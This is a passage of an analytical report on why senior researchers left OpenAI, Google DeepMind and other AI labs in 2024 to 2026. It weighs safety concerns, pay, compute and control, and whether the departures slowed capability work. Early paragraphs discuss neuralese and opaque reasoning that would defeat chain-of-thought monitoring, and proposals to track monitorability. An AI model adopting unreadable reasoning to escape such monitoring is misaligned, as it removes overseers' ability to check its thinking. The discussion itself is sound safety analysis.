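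People disagree on technical grounds about whether to set a limit in advance. One contributor to the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues against waiting to test each finished model, because "it is hard to win a fight when the model is trained". By then many people have worked on it for months and want to release it, and the test results will be open to interpretation. A rule about architecture would settle the matter before training began. But a crude rule would also forbid modest loops like the one Pachocki described, which would greatly reduce efficiency and perhaps not improve safety.

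Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published four days after Pachocki's essay, offers a compromise. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, wants labs to report their models' opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without writing anything readable. Outside evaluators would verify the figures, including those for advanced internal prototypes. Labs would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability, and indicate roughly how much they invest in less readable architectures. That last disclosure would reveal some of their compute allocation, which labs have kept almost entirely private.

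### When a departure is evidence of danger

People who treat these exits as warnings are making an inference from what insiders do to what insiders know. Its strength depends on how often safety staff would leave anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders put the chance that a lab is hiding a serious danger at 5%. If it is, its head of safety has a 60% chance of leaving within a year. If it isn't, the chance is still 30%, because people also leave over ordinary disagreements, better offers and exhaustion. After a departure, the chance of a hidden danger is:

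(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 0.10

The departure doubles the estimated probability of a hidden danger, but one remains unlikely. In a summer when executives of all kinds were leaving OpenAI, the 30% chance of a departure without a hidden danger should be set higher, so the departure should raise the estimate by less.

It is easy to overrate several departures as evidence of a safety problem. If seven people leave and each departure independently doubles the odds of a problem, a 5% probability rises to 87%. But the people who left OpenAI in 2024 knew one another, and several worked on the same team. If they all resigned over the same policy, the seven departures are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

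A departure is more informative when the researcher gives up a lot of money to make it. Kokotajlo gave up shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth so that he would remain free to criticise the company. If a safety researcher has a 20% chance of doing something like that when there is a hidden danger and a 2% chance when there isn't, the same calculation gives about a 34% chance of a hidden danger. Even so, the sacrifice mainly shows that he was sincere. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. That is a forecast about its leaders, and it could be wrong even if he sincerely believed it.

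What a departing researcher discloses usually matters more than the departure. Leike revealed that a team with a well-known promise of compute was short of it, and other people confirmed this. His disclosure showed a failure to support safety work, but not a dangerous model. Sutskever's case produced far more speculation. After the board crisis people asked "What did Ilya see?", and Hetzner mentions a report that a secret project on reasoning may have been involved. OpenAI did have striking unreleased results by then. But people can see the same result and decide differently about whether to leave: Pachocki writes that he and a colleague spent a night in mid-2023 trying to take in what those results implied, and he stayed and became chief scientist.

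The October dismissals are a different kind of evidence, because the three did not choose to leave. Outsiders can learn from their removal how OpenAI judged them, and the danger they describe was already public. Korbak had said in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that a move to architectures with unreadable reasoning was probably the most worrying threat to monitoring. Pachocki had published his own account of declining monitorability more than three weeks before news of the dismissals broke.

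The absence of departures is weak evidence of safety either way, since someone who knows about a serious danger may stay to work on it. Pachocki was in charge of OpenAI's research direction when he ended his essay by writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Few of the people who left have given a plainer warning.

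## The view that most departures are about pay, resources and control

Most researchers who leave a frontier lab join a competitor or start a company. They thank their old colleagues and don't issue any warnings. On this view, outsiders should usually take such moves at face value, as people in very high demand changing jobs to get more money, compute or control over their own work.

Departures are easy to overinterpret. Reporters write about the famous researcher who leaves and seldom about the hundreds who stay. A dispute over the future of AI makes a better story than a signing bonus, and it is a more flattering explanation for the person who left. Many departing researchers also join a lab with the same main approach. Someone who moves between companies that train large language models almost certainly did not leave because he thinks such models are a dead end.

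A rough way to tell the causes apart is to ask what offer would have made the person stay. Outsiders can rarely find out, but a few of the labs' counteroffers have become public.

### How many people leave

The best-known figures on turnover come from an investor. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, published them in its 2025 report on hiring in technology. It used its own database of career histories to estimate how many of the people a company had hired were still there two years later. A two-year figure converts to a yearly one like this:

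yearly loss = 1 − √(share still there after two years)

| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

SignalFire considered OpenAI's rate similar to those of large technology companies. If so, the labs lose people no faster than those companies do, and Anthropic and DeepMind lose them more slowly. But the figures predate the 2026 departures and cover recent hires of all kinds, so they are weak evidence about research leaders.

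The same report found that engineers were about eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic clearly attracted people, but the ratios can't show whether they came for the shares, the research or the company's reputation for safety.

In July 2026, Google said that its attrition rate for AI staff in the first half of the year was lower than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of the people it offered AI jobs accepted, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Without the attrition rates themselves, nobody can compare Google with another company. An attrition rate also gives the departure of a new graduate the same weight as that of Gemini's co-leader, so it can be low even when a lab loses the people it most needs.

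Even a contented lab should expect to lose well-known people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has 30 researchers famous enough to make headlines, and that each has a 12% chance of leaving in any year:

chance that at least one leaves = 1 − 0.88³⁰ ≈ 0.98

In the summer of 2026, six famous researchers announced within seven weeks that they were leaving Google. Four of them left together, so the six made roughly three separate decisions. By the same arithmetic, a lab has a 72% chance of at least three such decisions in a year, but only about 1% in any particular seven weeks. Reporters notice whichever seven weeks turn out worst, so the cluster is less surprising than a 1% event would be. Still, ordinary turnover alone probably doesn't explain it, and several people may have been responding to the same pressures.

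### The pull of a share listing

One of those pressures was money. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) noted that their shares might rise much further than those of companies already public. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips its own researchers* put Google's value at $4 trillion, so the company would have to add another $4 trillion for an employee's shares to double.

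"There's a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs," one employee told Nolan, meaning labs that had not yet listed their shares. Employees also blamed aggressive offers from rivals and frustration at being behind. Google responded with large bonuses and share grants for some staff, as it had done earlier when Meta was trying to hire its researchers. Bonuses don't reduce the workload, though, and one engineer who had long worked 60-hour weeks said that people burn out under constant pressure.

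Some people left for reasons unrelated to pay, compute or research. Sources told Axios that Google's deal with the Pentagon often came up in exit interviews. Google disputed that many employees were leaving because of it.

Money probably explains the moves of ordinary engineers better than those of the most famous researchers. An engineer who joins a lab shortly before it goes public may become rich for the first time. Someone who is already rich has less to gain, though most would still want more money.

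### Shazeer and Jumper

Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer, left Google in 2021 to run the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring back Shazeer and key members of his team and to get their technology (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*). He became a co-leader of Gemini, then announced on 17 June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. He praised his colleagues and called the decision difficult, but gave no reason for it.

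The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* argued that if neither money nor prestige could keep people like Shazeer and Jumper, the problem might not be pay. That may be right, but the $2.7 billion is weak evidence for it, because Google had already spent that money and people stay in a job because of what they would lose by leaving. OpenAI's offer to Shazeer doesn't appear to be public.

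虎嗅网's *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, blamed Google's bureaucracy for Shazeer's move to OpenAI. In 2021 he couldn't get approval to release Meena, a chatbot he had championed. After his return, conversational products still needed months of reviews by several departments. Google had also removed a controversial post of his from its internal forum and limited what he could post there. This is a commentator's reconstruction, and it explains his first exit well. It is less clear that the same frustrations caused the second, when he was one of the most powerful people working on Gemini.

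Shazeer's new job is some evidence of what he wanted. Mark Chen welcomed him as OpenAI's head of architecture research. OpenAI has the same main approach as Google, so Shazeer can't have been rejecting it. But Tworek accused the big labs of neglecting new architectures, and Shazeer may have wanted more time or compute for them than he had at Google. No account of his departure seems to describe a proposal that Google refused. A desire for control over his own work best explains his move, and pay may have contributed.

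John Jumper announced that he was moving to Anthropic two days after Shazeer's announcement. He had shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A few weeks later the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team, which could be read as a sign that the company had lost interest in his kind of science.

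The timing doesn't fit that explanation well. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, a DeepMind spokesperson said that many of the team's members had moved more than a year earlier. The breakup didn't surprise outside scientists. John Moult, who co-founded the contest at which AlphaFold proved itself, said that DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and had passed it. "What's the next mission?" he asked. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard, said she would have done the same.

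A researcher whose best-known project is largely finished has a natural reason to consider other jobs, even if he hasn't lost an argument. Like Jumper, two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, joined Anthropic, according to Nolan. Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought in little direct revenue, so Jumper may have doubted that the company would back another project like it. That would be a kind of research-direction dispute, but there is no direct evidence that he doubted this.

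### Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu

Hassabis stayed at Alphabet, although commentators often grouped his change of role with the departures. He and Pichai gave compatible reasons for the change in their messages to staff. Hassabis wrote that AGI was close and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been spending much of his time on work outside the company, and that the two had long discussed a role devoted to shaping AGI. Hassabis would also put more effort into Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

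Others described a conflict between science and revenue. ARY News' *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026), a Reuters report, cited earlier interviews in which former colleagues said that Hassabis often put scientific work ahead of making money for Google. Three people said he had made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective. Insiders also said he had worked against projects that might have brought in revenue or helped Google compete. His allies at the company denied that he neglected the business.

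The same report gives the best evidence that the change would affect research. Senior leaders at Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells AI services, welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment. A source with direct knowledge said the appointment was expected to make Gemini more product-oriented. Another source, cited in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), said Kavukcuoglu had been more involved in recent model releases than Hassabis and was good at handling Google's internal politics.

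There is much less evidence of a specific quarrel. The Week's *Google* (2026), a summary of press commentary, quotes the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who wrote that people close to DeepMind suspected a falling-out among senior executives. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription company, wrote that Google needed to catch up on coding while Hassabis considered other research, such as world models, more important to his long-term goal. Shipper's explanation is plausible, but he is an outsider and didn't cite any decision that the two sides had disputed.

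Of the three explanations, control best fits Hassabis's case, but it is unclear whether he gave it up or lost it. One engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from him for some time. Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while". These accounts are consistent with each other, and with either a handover that Hassabis wanted or a gradual removal that he didn't.

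Kavukcuoglu gained authority over the models he was already largely running. His case shows that a senior researcher at Google could still get more control by staying.

### Discovery Loop

Google told Axios that Dean's departure was unconnected to Hassabis's new role, despite the timing. Dean's partners in the startup Discovery Loop are Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. They want an AI system to help propose an experiment, run it, judge the result and choose the next one, with many cycles running at once. 刘 (2026), in *只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*, reports that the company will first try this on its own machine-learning algorithms, then extend it to chip design, biology, drugs and materials. Le acknowledged that current models are still poor at coming up with new ideas worth testing, so people will share that part at first.

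At a Stanford University event about twelve hours after Dean left Google, someone asked him what he could do outside the company that he couldn't do inside it. He didn't criticise Google. According to 刘, he first said that everyone at a small company can focus on one goal without the distractions of a large organisation. He also said that a small, well-funded team can now rent the sort of computing power that once only a company like Google had.

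Dean and his colleagues seem to have decided quickly. 凤凰网's *谷歌AI一夜巨震，Gemini换帅，首席科学家带三个大牛出走创业* (2026), relaying foreign press reports, says Dean began seriously considering a start-up only about five weeks before the announcement. That counts against the idea that he left after a long, unsuccessful fight for a project. It also means he began considering it around the beginning of July, roughly two weeks after Shazeer announced his exit. Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals had led Gemini together, so one departure may have encouraged the next, but the dates alone can't prove it.

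Pichai held several meetings to persuade the four to stay. What he offered is not public, but he seems very unlikely to have refused Google's chief scientist a large amount of compute, and a start-up could not match Google's total supply. Scarce compute is therefore a poor explanation for Dean's departure, and pay is not much better after 27 years at Google. The New York Times reporter Cade Metz, as quoted in The Week, attributed the departure to "a deep pool of venture funding and the chance to run his own company". The chance to run his own company fits Dean's own account better than the venture funding does.

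Dean's remark to the New York Times about decisions outside a company's purest financial interests is also about control. Nolan relays it as a point about working outside a public company. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Dean may have meant that the founders want to pursue research with no obvious product. But the four have taken money from outside investors, who will presumably expect a return eventually. The venture capital firms Khosla Ventures and Radical Ventures led the first funding round, according to 凤凰网, and at the time the company had not disclosed the amount or its valuation.

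Ghemawat gave a more technical reason. He and Dean built much of the software that runs Google's data centres, and 凤凰网 reports his view that it was designed for search, advertising and other huge consumer products. It has to be stable and run for years, whereas Discovery Loop needs systems that researchers can change quickly and use to run many experiments in parallel. This is partly a disagreement about how to do research, but Ghemawat seems to have concluded that Google's systems suited its business, not that the company had made a mistake.

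Vinyals's and Le's motives are harder to judge because most reports treat them as Dean's companions. Le had worked at Google on programs that design neural networks and search for new learning algorithms, so Discovery Loop continues an old interest of his. Vinyals gave up a job as a technical leader of Gemini. The simplest explanation is that he wanted to work with trusted colleagues on a new project, though there is little evidence for this beyond the fact that he joined them.

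Alphabet's investment makes a bitter dispute less likely. Companies don't usually fund people they have fallen out with, and Pichai said Google would collaborate with the new company on research into machine-learning systems. The investment doesn't explain why the four couldn't do the same research inside DeepMind. The best explanation in their statements is that they wanted an organisation with no other purpose.

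### Moves at other labs

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, is a useful case for this view because it faced few of the pressures that researchers at larger companies complain about. It raised about $2 billion in July 2025 and had released one product, a tool for adapting other people's models, by January 2026. A lab with so few customers can use most of its compute for research. Even so, two co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, and a founding researcher, Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI that month.

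The companies disagreed about why Zoph left. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) relays a report that Murati told her staff she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's products, told her own staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati dismissed him on the Wednesday. She added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct. Murati may have had a complaint about Zoph and also known that he was about to leave, so both accounts of the sequence of events could be right.

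A former OpenAI researcher in touch with people at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The researcher also mentioned frustration over the company's unclear product plans, but said it had recently been resolved. Kahn and Goldman suggested that the lab may also have had trouble getting enough chips. Zoph was to report to Simo rather than to Chen, the head of research, so he may have wanted to work on products. After a short stay, he was leaving OpenAI again by late June, and Axios described that exit as unexplained.

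Andrew Tulloch, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, joined Meta in late 2025, when it was reportedly offering some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Albergotti described him as one of the highest-paid employees in the technology industry. Pay is a reasonable guess about why he joined, but it did not keep him there for a year, and his reasons for leaving are unclear. He waited for the launch of the Muse models before he left, which suggests that he wasn't in a hurry to get away from his colleagues.

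At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, half of the twelve founders had left by February 2026. They left in very different circumstances, so the number alone doesn't show a dispute over the company's direction. Kyle Kosic went back to OpenAI. Igor Babuschkin left to start an investment firm and said he also wanted to support research on AI safety. Greg Yang stepped back because he had Lyme disease. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their exits within about a day of each other, and Musk then said a reorganisation had required the company to part with some people. Of these five, only Babuschkin gave a reason related to what AI companies should research, and he didn't accuse xAI of refusing to do that research.

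Lin Junyang, the technical leader of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen language models, announced in March 2026 that he was stepping down. His short post gave no reason, but press reports linked his exit to a reorganisation of the Qwen team. If the reports are right, a dispute over control is the most likely cause. Scientific disagreement may also have played a part, because a reorganisation changes who decides what to research.

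### When a shortage of compute is a scientific dispute

Pay is fairly easy to separate from a dispute over research direction, but compute is much harder, because a lab that refuses compute to a project has usually judged that other research matters more. The clearest examples come from Google's researchers.

Before 2023, researchers at Google Brain, one of the two labs that merged to form Google DeepMind, received credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where prices rose and fell with demand. *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted by The Star, describes how they pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Under this system a researcher had to convince only a few colleagues, rather than an executive, that an idea was good.

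Google kept a pool of compute for individual researchers after the merger, but it shrinks when the company is training a large model. Andrew Dai, a former researcher at the lab, said one training run in 2024 led Google to pause some projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work as a result. Researchers who want more compute now often choose short-term questions that might improve the next version of Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, said some people at the top labs work on language models even though they are more interested in other research, because they won't get any chips otherwise.

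Google's researchers also have to compete with its customers for chips. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimate that Google is selling Anthropic more than a fifth of the TPUs (its own AI chips) it will ship between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027. They blame DeepMind's losses on poor compute allocation and a slow, timid culture, and believe the head of Google Cloud won an internal dispute over chips. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research to investors and had been telling clients for months that DeepMind was in decline, so it had a reason to defend that view. Google says it allocates compute through a rigorous process. Pichai has said DeepMind's needs for building frontier models come first, though that would not help researchers whose projects are unrelated to those models.

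Dai was one such researcher. In the summer of 2025 he photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor its competitors could tell, so he wanted to build a model that understood images better. After talking to colleagues, he concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google, and left to found Elorian. Nobody seems to have rejected his idea in a meeting; he left because he expected a refusal. A disagreement about research can therefore end in a departure without becoming an open dispute.

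Anna Goldie's case comes closest to a test of what would make someone stay. When she was planning to leave DeepMind to start a company, DeepMind offered her more compute. She left anyway and co-founded Ricursive Intelligence, which has raised $335 million. She declined to say how much compute the company has, but said it was about as much as Google had offered her. If so, the amount of compute can't have been the deciding factor. She described having more control, saying that she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission". Shares in her own company may have mattered too, though she didn't mention them.

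Ioannis Antonoglou had plenty of compute at DeepMind while he worked on AlphaGo. Later, on Gemini, he thought the company was giving too few resources to post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning. He and his colleague Misha Laskin believed that reinforcement learning was the next frontier, but in 2024 it wasn't clear to them that Google would agree, and they left to found ReflectionAI. Within about a year, reinforcement learning had become part of the main approach at every leading lab, including Google. Antonoglou was short of resources and wanted to run his own company, but he had also disagreed with DeepMind about what to research.

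## Whether departures slow capability work

The four views have different implications for speed. Anyone who favours concentration should expect a lab to work faster once an internal critic leaves. Anyone who thinks labs neglect alternatives should expect the lab to do well for a while, then fall behind when a method it rejected succeeds elsewhere. If most departures are about pay and control, they mainly move skilled researchers between companies, and the field should progress at about the same rate. The safety view implies little about speed, since most of the people it concerns weren't doing capability work.

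### How a departure could change the pace

A departing researcher takes unwritten knowledge away from the lab. Code and internal reports record the methods that worked, but they are much less complete on the dozens that failed, or on which irregularities in a training run indicate a problem. Colleagues may spend months rediscovering a dead end that the researcher would have ruled out in one meeting. The loss is worse when people who share the same knowledge leave together, as Dean and his three partners did, because fewer people are left to ask.

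A rival that hires the researcher may gain that knowledge. A contract can forbid researchers to take code or documents, but they will still remember which approaches were a waste of time. If their former colleagues know this too, the first lab keeps the knowledge, and the rival can gain more than the first lab loses. This matters most when the rival is behind. Meta presumably hoped to gain similar knowledge when it made Shengjia Zhao, formerly of OpenAI, its chief scientist.

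The lab may also move faster on its main approach, though probably not because of the compute it recovers. If it closes a dissenting project that used 3% of its research compute, the main approach gets 100 units where it had 97. At a lab whose compute doubles every year, ordinary growth brings the same increase in about two weeks:

time gained = log₂(100 ÷ 97) × 365 days ≈ 16 days

Ending a dispute over research direction could help a lab more than losing a senior researcher hurts it. Although Hassabis stayed at Alphabet, Google Cloud executives expected fewer conflicts with DeepMind over scarce chips once Kavukcuoglu was in charge, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌大调整内幕* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters investigation. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on DeepMind's major decisions. Arjun Kharpal of CNBC, quoted in The Week, thought the reshuffle would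 turn attention towards making money and away from "moon shots". With less internal disagreement, a lab may also take longer to notice that it has chosen the wrong method, though the effect would take years to appear.

If the researcher founds a company, investors put new money into a method that the old lab wouldn't fund. But some of that money goes to bidding for the same scarce chips, so the field gets less additional research than the fundraising totals imply. Anthropic is the best example of how large the effect can be. Its founders left OpenAI and kept to much the same main approach, and about five years later Simo called Anthropic's gains a "wake-up call" for OpenAI. Even Tworek, who complains that the big labs are too alike, told Core Memory that Anthropic had impressed him by doing so much with less compute and a smaller team, as The Decoder reported. The founders' departure probably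 sped up the whole field by creating a serious competitor, but very few start-ups become one.

AI systems that do research make any one person's labour less important. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday implies that people supply about 24% of the labour. In a lab of 500 researchers, one person would account for roughly 0.05% of it. But agents also make a good choice of experiment more valuable, because each choice directs more labour. The departure of someone who runs experiments may therefore matter less to a lab than it once did, while the departure of someone unusually good at choosing them may matter more.

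### What happens after a leading scientist dies

The closest research from other sciences concerns scientists' deaths. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still active in research. For each paper that a scientist had published as senior author in the last five years of life, the economists used an algorithm to find other papers on the same topic from their titles, abstracts and keywords. They treated each cluster of papers as a small subfield, which gave them 3,076 subfields for the scientists who died.

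A subfield can grow or fade for reasons unrelated to a death, so the economists also needed subfields that had not lost anyone. For each dead scientist's paper they looked for similar ones in the same journal and year, with about as many authors and citations, by eminent scientists of about the same age who were still alive. This produced 31,142 comparison subfields. In simplified form, they calculated:

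effect of a death = (change where the scientist died) − (change where the scientist lived)

Papers by the dead scientists' former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the rise outweighed the fall:

(0.11 × −20.7%) + (0.89 × 8.6%) ≈ +5.4%

The economists directly estimated an overall increase of 5.2%, though the true figure could be zero. A large drop is very unlikely. The newcomers' work was also unusually good, with about 38% more papers that later ranked in the top 1% by citations. Most of the growth came from papers that did not build on the dead scientist's work.

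Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that the stars, while they were alive, had used control of grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. But fewer newcomers arrived where a star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

This partly supports the critics of concentration, because it suggests that a dominant figure can hold back alternatives without refusing any requests. But the pattern doesn't fit Tworek's case well. The dead scientists led their subfields, while at OpenAI in 2026 Pachocki was the leader and Tworek was the challenger. If the pattern carried over, Pachocki's departure would make OpenAI more open to new methods, and Tworek's would make it less open.

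There is good reason to doubt that this finding applies to frontier AI. The economists warn against applying their results to "big science", such as particle physics, where equipment is so expensive that one or a few large teams make up the whole field. Frontier AI resembles particle physics more than biology. A biologist can enter a dead colleague's subfield with an ordinary grant, but replacing the transformer takes an enormous training run.

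### Why a move to a rival is different

A researcher who leaves one lab for another can still use knowledge at the new one that nobody wrote down, and that would be lost if the researcher died. The researcher can also recruit former colleagues and, as far as confidentiality allows, answer their questions. Two other AlphaFold veterans ended up at Anthropic with Jumper.

The timing of resignations also makes their effect hard to measure. About 41% of the deaths in the study were sudden, so they were unrelated to how the research was going. But researchers choose when to resign, and may do so when their project or lab is doing badly. Poor results after a resignation can then look like its consequence when they are partly due to problems that led the researcher to leave.

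In their 2015 paper *Does the Mobility of R&D Labor Increase Innovation?*, Kaiser, Kongsted and Rønde followed Danish companies that did research between 1999 and 2004. Companies patented more after hiring research staff, especially staff from other companies that patented. When research staff left for another patenting company, their former employer also tended to patent more, possibly because they stayed in touch with former colleagues, so the two companies' combined patenting rose.

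An individual's performance may hold up less well after a move. In a 2008 study, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda found that star analysts at investment banks typically performed worse for at least five years after changing employers. The decline was largest among those who moved alone or to a weaker firm, while those who brought colleagues had no significant decline. Stock analysis is very different from training models, but a research leader also depends on a team, familiar software and people who understand what they mean. On this evidence, Dean was sensible to take three close colleagues with him.

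Neither study examined companies similar enough to AI labs to settle the question. The Danish companies worked in many industries and mostly did not compete, while frontier labs compete to build nearly the same product. Labs also keep their most valuable methods secret, so patent counts would miss much of what a departing researcher knows.

### Three departures and the models around them

The most direct approach is to compare a lab's models before and after it lost someone. For OpenAI in 2024, the evaluator METR has a suitable independent measure. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model can complete on half its attempts. The first row below gives these estimates as METR first published them in 2025.

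| Departure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | GPT-4 (March 2023): 5 minutes. GPT-4o (May 2024): 9 minutes | o1 (December 2024): 39 minutes. GPT-5 (August 2025): 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Tworek leaves OpenAI, January 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 beats OpenAI's models (November 2025). OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | OpenAI has GPT-6 Astra by August 2026 and an automated research intern by September |
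| Shazeer announces move from Google, June 2026 | Gemini 3 leads briefly (November 2025). Google is behind again by April 2026 | Google ranks eighth among labs (August). It never releases Gemini 3.5 Pro, but unveils Gemini 4 Argon in September |

The doubling time of METR's figure for OpenAI's models was about 16 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and about four months between GPT-4o and GPT-5. By this measure, progress was roughly four times as fast after Sutskever left. His absence shouldn't get the credit, because much of the speedup came from reasoning models, which OpenAI began working on while he was chief scientist. Chen names him among the people whose conviction kept that work going.

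About 15 months passed between the first persuasive results on reasoning, in mid-2023, and the release of o1-preview in September 2024. If that delay between an idea and a product is typical, OpenAI's models continued to depend on research from Sutskever's time until about August 2025. For Tworek, the equivalent date is April 2027. The models OpenAI released in 2026 may well include his work, so we can't use them to judge how much his departure slowed capability work.

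OpenAI also had problems before Tworek resigned. He told Core Memory that Google had caught up because OpenAI had made mistakes and moved too slowly, though he thought Google had also made many good decisions. According to The Decoder, he was vague about what was wrong but suggested that departures are sometimes a symptom of deeper problems. If that was true of his own departure, slow progress helped to cause it.

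### Google's late flagship

Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, announced his move to OpenAI on 17 June 2026. Google's flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was due that month but never came out. At first glance, Google looks like the clearest example of a lab that slowed down because someone left.

Google's trouble had started earlier. According to *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had put Google back in "catch-up mode" after its brief lead in November. At a meeting of hundreds of employees in April, Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged DeepMind to move faster. Many people expected Google to release 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May, but Pichai said there that it would come in June.

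Business Insider reported the first delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro on 25 June, eight days after Shazeer's announcement. 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro发布时间推迟至7月，旨在优化模型性能* (2026) relays Business Insider's explanation that Google had moved the release to July to collect more feedback from early testers. PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from three weeks later that the model was months behind schedule. Reuters reported that by August Google had delayed the model by two months because it still did worse than rivals' models in areas such as coding.

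Employees gave several explanations for the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro that did not involve Shazeer. A Chinese account of the Bloomberg story, 凤凰网's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), reports that Google changed the model's training data in late June to improve its coding, with disappointing results. People familiar with the work also mentioned the number of internal groups with a say in each release and the effort of fitting models into Search, Maps and YouTube. Google was also discussing the model's abilities and safety standards with the US government at the time.

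One DeepMind employee who had trained models told Axios that the delay went back years, to when Google was protecting its search business from ChatGPT and had not made coding agents a priority. 凤凰网's *谷歌旗舰大模型难产背后* (2026) relays this account and reports that six current and former employees thought low morale had contributed to the delay. Google denied that morale was holding back its models.

Shazeer's exit may have made these problems worse and delayed Google by some weeks. He helped invent the transformer, so he would have been useful to a lab struggling with its flagship, and the news can't have helped morale. But his exit can't have caused the weakness in coding, which was already worrying Google's leaders in April.

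On 11 August, 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) reported SemiAnalysis's observation that Google had fallen to eighth among labs on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Meta, xAI and some Chinese labs. This independent ranking combines the results of several tests. It covered models that Google had already released, so it too mostly reflects work from before Shazeer left.

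Google's smaller models kept improving despite the problems with its flagship. On 21 July it released Gemini 3.6 Flash, a cheaper and faster model, which scored 49% on the DeepSWE coding test, up from 37% for the previous version. These are Google's own figures, reported in 凤凰网's *Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌先交了两张草稿纸* (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash followed in September, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and a Month of AI Breakthroughs* (2026).

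Google then skipped 3.5 Pro. On the day it released 3.6 Flash, it announced that it had started pretraining Gemini 4 (凤凰网, *谷歌推出三款低成本Gemini模型 旗舰3.5 Pro延期未发*, 2026). It unveiled the first version, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, about ten weeks after that announcement and eight weeks after Dean and Vinyals left. Access went first to a small group of cybersecurity partners, then on 13 October to developers, businesses and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Two weeks later Kavukcuoglu announced a stronger model in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026) lists two others, Neon and Hydrogen.

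People disagreed at first about how far Argon closed the gap. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reported Google's statement that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks. She also cited a Bloomberg report, which Google called inaccurate, that some employees had found the model lacking in internal tests. Either way, Google released its new flagship within four months of losing all three of Gemini's leaders, which is some evidence against the idea that such losses stop a large lab in the short run. But much of the design must have existed before pretraining began, so Gemini 4 probably reflects a good deal of work by Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals. Assuming a 15-month delay, Google's models from late 2027 would be a better test of how well the company manages without them.

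### Why the comparison cannot isolate one person

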